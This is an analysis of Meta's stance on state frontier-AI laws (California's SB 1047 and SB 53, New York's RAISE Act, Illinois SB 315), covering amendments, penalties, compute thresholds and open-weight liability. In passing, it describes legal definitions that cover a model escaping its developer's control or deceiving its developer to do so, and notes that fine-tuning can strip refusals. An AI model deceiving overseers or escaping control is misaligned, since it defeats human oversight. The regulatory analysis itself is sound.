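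| State laws would fragment regulation | Disagreed. California might have to act alone if Congress did not |

Newsom's main criticism was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. If the legislature had acted on this criticism, it would not have helped Meta, because the new law could have covered more models, including ones as small as Llama 3.1. Sherman did not ask for wider coverage in the passages that newspapers quoted from his letter.

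Newsom's other objection was closer to Meta's interests. He wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Duties that depend on use fall mostly on whoever deploys the system. The developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who that is, so such a law would leave it with fewer duties. LeCun had argued for much the same division. The weakness of this approach is that a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous even if its developer published it for harmless purposes.

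Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that developers should adopt safety protocols. This suggests that he did not accept all of Meta's case.

### What influenced the governor

Newsom's veto message did not mention open models, but he had raised the subject twelve days earlier. On 17 September, at a San Francisco conference held by the software company Salesforce, he said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. So he knew of Meta's main argument and gave it some weight before the veto.

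Newsom could have heard it from many people, however. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, had asked him for a veto in a letter on 15 August. In a separate letter to the Assembly's Speaker, House Science Committee Democrats argued that the bill would push developers towards closed models. Google and Microsoft had sent lawmakers long letters, and more than 130 startup founders had signed one circulated by Y Combinator. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, had also opposed the bill. Meta's letter had reached Newsom's staff in June, but he did not single it out in his public remarks.

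Newsom was also cautious about AI regulation in general before Meta entered the debate. At a symposium in May, a month before Sherman wrote Meta's letter, he warned that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated AI, but also said that the state had an obligation to lead, Local News Matters reported. On 2 July Patterson told Wiener that the governor seemed to want a hands-off approach. Meta's letter may have strengthened that inclination.

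A veto message also justifies the governor's decision to supporters, opponents and future donors, so it might not list every reason or give the most important one first. But there is some evidence that Newsom meant his call for better-founded rules. After the veto, he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to design a framework for regulating the same class of models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

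## SB 53: what Meta said and what the law requires

SB 53 began in 2025 as a modest bill about whistleblowers and the CalCompute cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. On 8 July Wiener added safety duties for developers of frontier models, based on advice from Newsom's working group, and the arguments of 2024 resumed. Meta was much less involved in them than it had been the year before.

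### Meta's position on the record

Meta is not among the registered supporters or opponents of SB 53 listed in Bennett (2025), *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, written for a hearing on 16 July. It is also missing from the lists that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published for its hearing on 11 September and from those that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) issued a day later. Anthropic registered its support. Legislative staff list only formal positions, so Meta may still have sent private letters or held private meetings about the bill.

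After Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, Meta said that it "supports balanced AI regulation" and that the California law "is a positive step in that direction", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The news report *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) names the spokesperson as Christopher Sgro and adds that Meta had not publicly opposed the bill. In its statement, Meta did not say which provisions it liked or disliked, and the statement came too late to affect whether the bill became law.

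Some coverage implies clearer support or opposition from Meta than the evidence shows. KQED introduced Meta's statement by reporting that other AI developers "got behind" Wiener's effort, but Meta had stayed publicly neutral until the bill became law. Industry Insider mentions Meta immediately after remarking that heavy lobbying late in the session suggested that "not everyone is a fan" of the bill, but that remark is not evidence of what Meta itself asked for.

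The other reason to count Meta as an opponent is that it belongs to trade groups that opposed the bill. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that CCIA and Chamber of Progress urged Newsom to veto SB 53, while Meta welcomed the law after he signed it. Meta may have agreed with the groups in private, but publicly it took no side before the signing and was mildly favourable afterwards.

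### What the trade groups objected to

The Assembly committee's September analysis lists Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed to the bill outright. It lists CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet as "opposed unless amended", meaning they offered to drop their opposition in return for specific changes. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider since the latest amendments on 5 September.

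CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet sent a joint letter that praised those amendments and asked for more. They first objected that the bill put its main duties only on companies with large revenues. They wrote that a small company could also build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The governor's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But dropping the revenue test would have given a startup that trained a very large model the same duties as Meta. That is hard to reconcile with Sherman's concern for startups in 2024, which is a good reason not to treat the letter as a statement of Meta's views.

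The groups' second complaint was much closer to Meta's old argument. They wrote that other companies routinely fine-tune models in ways that could increase the risk, so the bill should state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. In July they had also asked that a developer not be liable for other people's fine-tuning. That request came under a heading that mentioned "areas of competing viewpoints in industry", so the companies behind the letter may not all have agreed on it.

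They also objected to sending the state a risk summary every three months, which they thought was unnecessary and could become a target for hackers. They considered existing whistleblower law sufficient and wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

In a letter quoted by the Senate's analysts, Chamber of Progress called the bill's definition of catastrophic risk vague and complained that developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario". The second claim exaggerates, because the bill covered only a few kinds of very large disaster. Chamber of Progress also objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that appeared in neither the July draft nor the final text, so the letter may have been aimed partly at an earlier version.

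### What the law requires

SB 53 as enacted imposes a few duties on every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The other duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer:

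- decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does if they could;
- reviews those findings before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside experts and recognised standards;
- protects unreleased weights from theft and responds to serious incidents.

The law leaves the content of these policies to the developer. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

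SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. As under SB 1047, a developer therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model.

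Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, listing its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card, the technical description that many companies already publish, can serve as the report. The requirements could still mean new work for Meta, which had published little about dangerous capabilities in its Llama models.

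Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This rule matters for open-weight models because fine-tuning easily removes trained refusals. A company that presented refusals as lasting protection against misuse could have trouble defending that claim as reasonable.

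The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

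### How the bill changed after July

The privacy committee approved the July draft by ten votes to none, with amendments that Wiener had accepted. Some of these made the bill stricter, such as lowering the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50 and adding a yearly audit by an independent firm. Most of the changes over the summer made the bill less strict.

| | July draft with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
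|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue that triggers the main duties | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Safety document | Describes tests and precautions "in specific detail" | Describes the developer's approach |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Changes to who is covered | The Attorney General could make them by regulation | Only the legislature can, on advice from the Department of Technology |
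| Risks from a developer's internal use of its models | The developer publishes its assessments | The developer sends the state confidential summaries |
| Theft or unauthorised alteration of weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | Included contractors and unpaid advisers | Only employees with responsibility for serious risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on intent and danger | $1 million |

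The auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. The committee had delayed the requirement until 2030 because few firms could yet do this work. Its September analysis attributes the removal of the audit and the other cuts to "opposition concerns", but not to any particular company or group.

The new penalty clause was lighter in some respects but harsher on minor violations. Under the July amendments, the maximum penalty for an unintentional violation that endangered nobody was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The September text dropped both protections when it replaced the scale of penalties with a single maximum. The trade groups' complaint that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million was therefore fair, although the penalty depends on severity and should normally be far lower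 for a harmless mistake.

### Whose fine-tuning counts

The July amendments counted towards the compute threshold the original training and "any subsequent fine-tuning", without saying whose. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a stranger fine-tunes a copy with another 2 × 10^25. Together they have used

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

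which is over the threshold. A developer could have worried that the stranger's work would bring it under the law. The final text counts only modifications that "the developer applies", so the original company stays at 9 × 10^25 and outside the law, whatever other people do with its model.

The stranger's position is less clear. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative, covering both the initial training and later modifications. If a court therefore added the original company's 9 × 10^25 operations to the stranger's total, the stranger would become a frontier developer. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that only the stranger's own 2 × 10^25 operations count. The cumulative reading would also make a frontier developer of anyone who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a frontier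 model. A court would be unlikely to accept that result, because the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

On the more natural reading of SB 53, a company that fine-tunes someone else's published frontier model takes on duties only if its own work exceeds 10^26 operations. It could therefore use a great deal of computing on the model without having to publish anything under the law. SB 1047 would have made the company responsible at less than a third of that threshold.

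### What the original developer owes for a modified copy

Suppose a developer with Meta's revenue uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and then releases it. A stranger removes the model's refusals and puts the altered copy online. The developer had to publish a report when it released the original, but it doesn't have to publish another for the stranger's version, because the duty applies to a developer that deploys a model, and the stranger deployed the altered copy.

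The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers open-weight releases. If it is foreseeable that people will remove a model's refusals and that the modified model could help someone build a weapon, the risk comes from the developer's decision to publish. The developer's safety framework should therefore explain how the developer assesses that risk. The law doesn't specify a test, but a developer that promises in its framework to test maliciously fine-tuned versions of its models must do so.

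The duty to report incidents could also apply to modified copies. It covers incidents "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models, and the law does not specify whether a copy altered by someone else still counts as the developer's model. If such a copy contributed to a mass killing, a cautious developer would report the incident. In July, the trade groups called such reporting infeasible for a company that doesn't control the system involved. That was an exaggeration, since the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The final law also requires only a short description and allows later corrections.

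The groups did not get the explicit exclusion they wanted for models that others had substantially modified. The remaining uncertainty is much less serious than it was under SB 1047 because SB 53 imposes much lighter duties. It has no release ban and does not require developers to take reasonable care to prevent misuse. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* concludes that the law "does not impose downstream liability". A developer that publishes a truthful risk assessment, follows its framework and reports what it learns has complied with SB 53 even if a modified copy of its model causes a disaster, although victims could still sue under other law.

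### Meta's 2024 objections applied to SB 53

SB 53 removes or greatly weakens most of the objections that Sherman raised against SB 1047.

| Meta's objection in 2024 | How far it applies to SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The bill misunderstands AI | Partly. The law still uses compute to decide which models it covers |
| It requires developers to meet standards that don't exist | Hardly at all. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds |
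| Its obligations on open-source providers are unrealistic | Hardly at all. Some uncertainty remains over reporting incidents with modified copies |
| It makes it harder for startups to compete | Hardly at all. The main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| It deters innovation in California | Much less. Penalties are lower and there are no damages |
| It makes AI less safe by discouraging openness | Much less. The law gives developers little reason to withhold weights |
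| It fragments regulation | Still applies |

The complaint about standards disappeared because the legislature stopped asking whether a developer's precautions were sufficient. The Attorney General can now mostly ask whether the company published what the law requires and did what it promised. A developer with an undemanding framework can comply easily, and the main pressure to do better comes from outsiders who read it. The July draft would have put more pressure on developers by requiring them to explain why they were releasing each model. The final law requires the results of risk assessments but not those explanations.

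SB 53 does more to protect startups than Wiener did in 2024, when he relied on the high cost of training to keep small companies out of the bill's scope. A startup that trained a frontier model would have only the lighter duties. Meta's indirect argument, that startups would suffer if large developers stopped publishing their weights, is also much weaker when publishing weights adds so little legal risk.

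SB 53's lower penalties are relevant to the argument about innovation. For a model trained with $150 million of compute, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation, fifteen times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. Penalties for several SB 53 violations could add up, but the law itself does not expose developers to hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, as SB 1047 could have.

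Of the objections, SB 53 does least to address regulatory fragmentation. It stops California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but it can't bind other states. New York's legislature had already passed a bill with a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 does let the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of SB 53's reporting rules if the federal rule is at least as strict.

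Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only the largest models, which was Newsom's main criticism of the earlier bill. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models might one day pose serious risks and that it might then need to pass another law. From 2027, the Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year on whether to change the law's definitions.

### Explanations for Meta's milder tone

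The best-supported explanation is that Meta had much less to object to. Sherman's complaint about open-source providers had centred on duties to prevent misuse of modified copies. SB 53 imposed no such duties, and the summer's amendments made it lighter still. Wiener had also appealed directly to the major AI companies about the narrower bill, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*. Meta had published its own safety framework in February 2025, so the law's main requirement was not new to it. This evidence is circumstantial because Meta did not give its reasons, but it fits the word "balanced" in the company's statement.

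Meta may also have expected SB 53 to become law whatever the company did. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to PolicyRisk, but the legislature had also passed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. His attitude had changed more than the legislature's. Wiener worked with Newsom's office and built SB 53 around a report that Newsom had commissioned, which made another veto much less likely, though CCIA and Chamber of Progress still asked for one.

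The idea that Meta saw SB 53 as a template for a federal rule has the least evidence. Meta did not mention federal law in its quoted statement, whereas OpenAI said the law created a path towards "harmonization with the federal government", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Sherman's complaint about fragmentation suggests that Meta would have welcomed a single national standard, but it does not suggest that Meta accepted SB 53 for that reason.

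It is also possible that Meta went back to leaving the public argument to trade groups, as it had before June 2024. In 2025 CCIA and TechNet again argued that developers should not be held responsible for other people's modifications to their models. If Meta still held that view, it could let the groups argue for it and avoid a public dispute with Wiener and Newsom. Only internal documents or the groups' correspondence with their members could show whether Meta did this.

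## New York's RAISE Act: trade groups' letters and Meta's own record

Meta said even less about the RAISE Act than it had about SB 53. There is no known letter, memo or statement on the bill in the company's own name, either from before the legislature passed it in June 2025 or from the six months Governor Hochul then took to act on it.

On 3 December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. This suggests that Meta lobbied on the bill, but does not show whether it wanted a veto or amendments. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, said he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies it would affect. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he recalled "very substantive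 engagement" from some groups and none from others, but did not say whether Meta had engaged.

The public opposition included groups with ties to Meta. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reports that Tech:NYC, which it describes as representing Google and Meta, strongly urged a veto. Tech:NYC (2025) said on 18 June that the RAISE Act and other new bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress had signed a joint letter on 12 May, published as R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The AI Alliance wrote to the legislature's leaders on 10 June, and NetChoice and CCIA each called for a veto on 17 June.

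The AI Alliance also paid for advertisements, starting on 23 November, while Hochul was still deciding. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that they cost between $17,000 and $25,000. They may have reached more than two million people. The advertisements were mainly about jobs, whereas the Alliance's letter to legislators had been about open models. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent much more, over $100,000, on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

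Field lists Cornell and New York University among the Alliance's members, alongside Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. The Alliance's advertisements do not show that Cornell opposed the bill. Meta is more likely to have agreed with them, since it helped to found the Alliance, but its membership does not establish that it did.

### What the groups argued

The letters repeat most of Sherman's arguments against SB 1047, but each group chose a somewhat different set. AI Alliance (2025) came closest to Meta's arguments. It called the bill a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York and predicted that startups would lose access to the models they depend on. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) gave NetChoice's objections without mentioning open models. CCIA (2025) focused on other people's use of a developer's model and the bill's effect on open research.

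| Argument | Groups that made it | Part of Meta's 2024 case? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | R Street Institute and its co-signers, AI Alliance, Hedger, CCIA | Yes |
| The bill would discourage open models | AI Alliance, CCIA | Yes |
| Startups would suffer | R Street Institute and its co-signers, AI Alliance, CCIA | Yes |
| The bill's standards are unclear | AI Alliance, Hedger | Yes, in the claim that standards did not exist |
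| State rules would conflict | R Street Institute and its co-signers, Hedger | Yes, briefly |
| Training compute is a poor measure of risk | AI Alliance | Possibly, in the charge that the bill misunderstood AI |
| Required safety documents are compelled speech | Hedger | Not in the published quotations |

The groups also wanted different things. NetChoice asked for a federal approach and for liability to fall on people who misuse a model. The joint letter stated a preference for laws against specific misuses, much as LeCun had in 2024. CCIA asked for more consultation.

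### A bill that changed under the letters

As with SB 1047, some objections were out of date by the time of the vote. The sponsors amended the bill twice after it was introduced in the Senate on 27 March 2025. The first version, the March print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had much in common with SB 1047. It required yearly audits and voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its users. The version that passed in June had neither provision, and Hochul later replaced most of what remained.

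| | March 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered | Covered if the compute cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban |
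| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, but for fewer kinds of incident |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Contract terms that shift liability | Void | No clause | No clause |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of the compute cost of all the developer's frontier models | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

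The joint letter of 12 May objected to the audits and to fines tied to spending on compute, so it was clearly aimed at the March version. The switch to fixed amounts helped the biggest spenders. The two formulas give the same maximum for a developer that has spent

$10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million

on training frontier models. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum first penalty fell from $50 million to $10 million. The letter also suggested that developers might need approval before releasing a model, which neither the March nor the June version required.

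On 9 June, three days before the Senate vote, the Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) still addressed the bill's middle version. The AI Alliance's letter, sent a day later, responded to the final version. It criticised a test, found only in that version, based on whether developers could foresee and prevent harmful uses.

### Would developers answer for uses beyond their control?

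CCIA said in its 17 June statement that the bill would hold developers responsible for how others used their tools, even where the developers had no control. It also said the bill would eliminate the "legal protections" developers use to manage that risk, exposing them to lawsuits over things they had not caused or intended.

CCIA did not say which protections it meant, but the closest match is a clause voiding contract terms that shifted liability to users. The clause appeared in the March version and the middle version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The passed version had dropped it before CCIA published its statement, and expressly allowed a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. At the end of June, the National Law Review nevertheless repeated the claim about lost legal protections.

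The fear of lawsuits was also largely misplaced. Under the passed bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), only the Attorney General could sue, and only for civil penalties or a court order. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not provide for damages. Victims could still have sued under other laws, as they could without the bill.

On misuse by other people, CCIA had more of a case. The March version attributed another person's harmful act to the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". An open-weight developer could have met that description simply by publishing a capable model. The passed bill attributed the harm to the developer only if all three of these conditions held:

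- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

If a stranger removed the refusals from a published frontier model and used it to make a biological weapon that injured 200 people, whether the first condition was met would depend on how much the model had helped. The second would be hard to prove, because a misuse can be possible without being probable. On the third, a developer would have a good answer if it had filtered its training data and tested maliciously fine-tuned versions, but a poor one if it had relied on refusals alone.

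The conditions depended on what the developer could reasonably have done, not on whether it still controlled the model. For an open-weight model, that mostly means what it could have done before release. The bill also didn't specify whether keeping the weights private counted as a security measure or safety protocol. If it did, an open-weight model would nearly always have met the third condition, and the developer's defence would have depended on the other two.

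CCIA's claim was therefore wrong about contract terms, misleading about lawsuits and overstated about third parties. A developer could have been held responsible for harm from a use it no longer controlled, but only if the harm was a foreseeable catastrophe that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced.

The bill's definition of critical harm narrowed this exposure further. The harm had to reach 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and it had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing what would be a serious crime "with no meaningful human intervention". If a person directed a cyberattack and used a model as an assistant, the attack would have fallen outside the definition. SB 1047 had covered such attacks on critical infrastructure. The AI Alliance's complaint that developers would have to account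 for an "indefinite range of downstream uses" doesn't fit a definition limited to these two causes.

In one respect, though, the RAISE Act was harder on original developers than SB 1047. The California bill moved responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with enough compute. The RAISE Act had no such compute threshold, and someone who fine-tuned a published model took on duties only if they had spent over $100 million training frontier models themselves. The original developer could pass on its duties by transferring all its intellectual property rights in the model, which an open licence does not do. If someone else retrained the model extensively, the original release would have been less likely to count as a substantial factor in any harm, but this protects the developer less than a fixed threshold does.

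Both NetChoice and the joint letter compared developers to car manufacturers, who don't pay for every accident or for a customer's speeding. Gounardes (2025), the bill's Senate sponsor, used the same comparison to argue the opposite, asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The comparison favours him because carmakers can be liable when a safer design would have prevented an injury, and the bill's third condition applied a similar test to AI models.

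### Open models, distillation and startups

Like SB 53, the bill counted publishing weights as deployment. An open-weight developer therefore had to put appropriate safeguards in place before releasing a model, and could not release it if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". As in SB 1047, reasonable care was not a complete defence to a breach of this prohibition. The prohibition is the best support in the bill's text for the AI Alliance's warning of a de facto ban.

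The warning was still overstated. A developer could have published any model that did not pose such a risk once modified, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss two months later showed one way to investigate that. The maximum penalty for a first violation, $10 million, would also have been a minor expense for a company of Meta's size. A court order could have had more effect, but only if it came before the model's release.

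The AI Alliance also predicted that providers would respond by forbidding New York companies to use their open models. This probably would not have worked, because the bill applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in New York, and a developer can't stop New Yorkers from running weights it has published elsewhere.

In its letter, the Alliance repeated the common criticism that training compute is a poor measure of risk. The bill's rule on knowledge distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities, partly addressed this. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

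The Alliance feared that this kind of rule would burden startups that build on frontier models. The passed bill would have avoided this in nearly all cases, because its duties applied only to "large developers", defined as those that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. If a startup spent $6 million distilling a frontier model, the resulting model would also have counted as a frontier model, but the startup would not have become a large developer.

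The same wording undermines a complaint from the other side, that deleting the distillation rule "let China off the hook". Lapowsky, who quotes a source making this complaint in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, explains that the rule was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. But DeepSeek would have been covered only if it had also passed the $100 million total, which counted only the final training run of each model. A company that kept its costs down by distilling other people's models might never have reached that figure.

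The joint letter cited New York's 2,000 AI startups, almost none of which could have spent enough to be covered by the bill. But the bill did not exempt companies without revenue, so it could have applied to a heavily funded laboratory that had no product yet. Transformer names Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example.

### The patchwork and compelled speech

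NetChoice argued that AI is by nature interstate commerce and that a "patchwork" of state laws would be a compliance nightmare. In June 2025 this was a prediction, because SB 1047 had been vetoed and no other state had a frontier AI law. It has since partly come true. California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Such differences are a nuisance, but a company can comply with both laws by meeting the shorter deadline everywhere.

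The joint letter went further, accusing New York of regulating developers nationwide regardless of their ties to the state. That was a reasonable reading of the Senate's March text, which contained no territorial limit, though the later versions added one.

Only Hedger's letter made an argument about compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express opinions as well as its power to silence them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a California law on children's online safety compelled businesses to speak by making them report on the harm their services might do. Hedger wrote that the RAISE Act had the same flaw because it made developers describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm".

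The precedent helps NetChoice less than he implied. That court's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York. The California law required companies to judge whether children might see harmful content, which is close to requiring an opinion about speech, whereas the RAISE Act required developers to describe their own tests and security measures. Courts generally allow states to require factual disclosures about a product. The argument isn't frivolous, though, because deciding which protections are "reasonable" takes some judgement. The same argument would apply to the safety frameworks that SB 53 and New York's final law require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* notes that the federal government might also use it.

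NetChoice's complaint about vagueness was partly sound. The bill relied heavily on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", which the Attorney General and the courts would have had to interpret. But Hedger also objected that developers would have to predict "reasonably foreseeable" misuse, a phrase the bill used in the conditions that limited a developer's responsibility.

### Hochul's rewrite

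New York's legislature usually holds a bill until the governor asks for it, which for a controversial bill can be as late as the end of the year, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Hochul used the time to negotiate. In early December she sent back a version that replaced the entire text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the sponsors won back some stricter provisions. She signed the text passed in June on 19 December, subject to the agreed amendments.

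Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's approval memo as saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". NetChoice and the AI Alliance had made a similar argument. The amending bill passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, around 19 March, so it seems to have been formally in force for about a week.

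The amendment, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaced the June text with a new article. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new article closely tracks SB 53. The amendment removed the release ban, the duty to install safeguards, the distillation rule and most requirements to report warning signs before harm occurs. The June text required developers to report the theft or malicious use of a model's weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law generally requires a report only after death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases the risk.

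The final law is stricter than SB 53 in several ways:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, counted from when they determine that it happened or have good reason to believe so.
- A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, where California asks for its general approach.
- Later violations can cost up to $3 million, three times California's maximum.
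- Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.
- The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements.

California remains stricter in protecting whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, and the sponsors had removed them from the bill before the June vote.

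The rewrite of the RAISE Act removed the provisions most like those Sherman had attacked in SB 1047, but the new revenue threshold did not exempt Meta.

### Incident reports on modified models

Hochul's memo also covered incident reports about frontier models that an unaffiliated third party has modified. Such a report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge with respect to that incident". This is a small concession to the argument Meta made in 2024, since it allows that the original developer may know little about what others have done with its model.

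The memo's sentence assumes that such reports may sometimes be necessary, so it isn't an exemption, though the words "if any" leave open when. The amended law contains neither that sentence nor any other rule on models that third parties have modified. It requires developers to report incidents "pertaining to" one of their frontier models, the same wording that leaves the question open in California. A court might consult the memo if the meaning were disputed, but it cannot change the statute.

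The concession may not matter much in practice, because New York, like California, requires little more than a short description and allows later corrections. An open-weight developer that learned of an attack from the news could meet the deadline by reporting the details it had and acknowledging that others were missing.

### How much the lobby got

Trade groups had asked for a veto, but the bill became law in a much weaker form. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules on the other. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify whose pressure influenced the law.

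Two anonymous sources who had reviewed Hochul's proposal told Lapowsky that it went further than Tech:NYC had sought. In talks with legislators, they said, the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, but the governor's draft did not reflect those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources were right, Hochul did not simply copy the requests of the one New York lobby that represented Meta, and her draft is poor evidence of what Meta wanted.

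The sources clearly disliked the proposal, so they had a reason to make it look extreme. They were also describing an opening offer, before the sponsors won back stricter terms. And a governor can concede more to an industry than a particular group asked for because she is worried about other groups in it. One source guessed that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had "scared her". The fund had just begun running advertisements attacking Bores during his campaign for Congress. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect government decisions, and Bores himself had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

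Hochul also had reasons to copy California's SB 53 that did not depend on any lobby. SB 53 was already law, and the largest companies already had to follow it. President Trump had also signed an executive order against state AI laws eight days before she signed the bill, and matching California made her law harder to attack as adding to a patchwork of state rules. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

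## The state bills of 2026 and open releases since the laws took effect

Illinois was the next state to build on California's law. Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented the AI provisions of SB 315 in committee on 13 May 2026. By the end of the month, the Senate had passed them 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) names Meta as one of the companies the bill would cover but does not quote it. Meta has no known statement for or against the bill.

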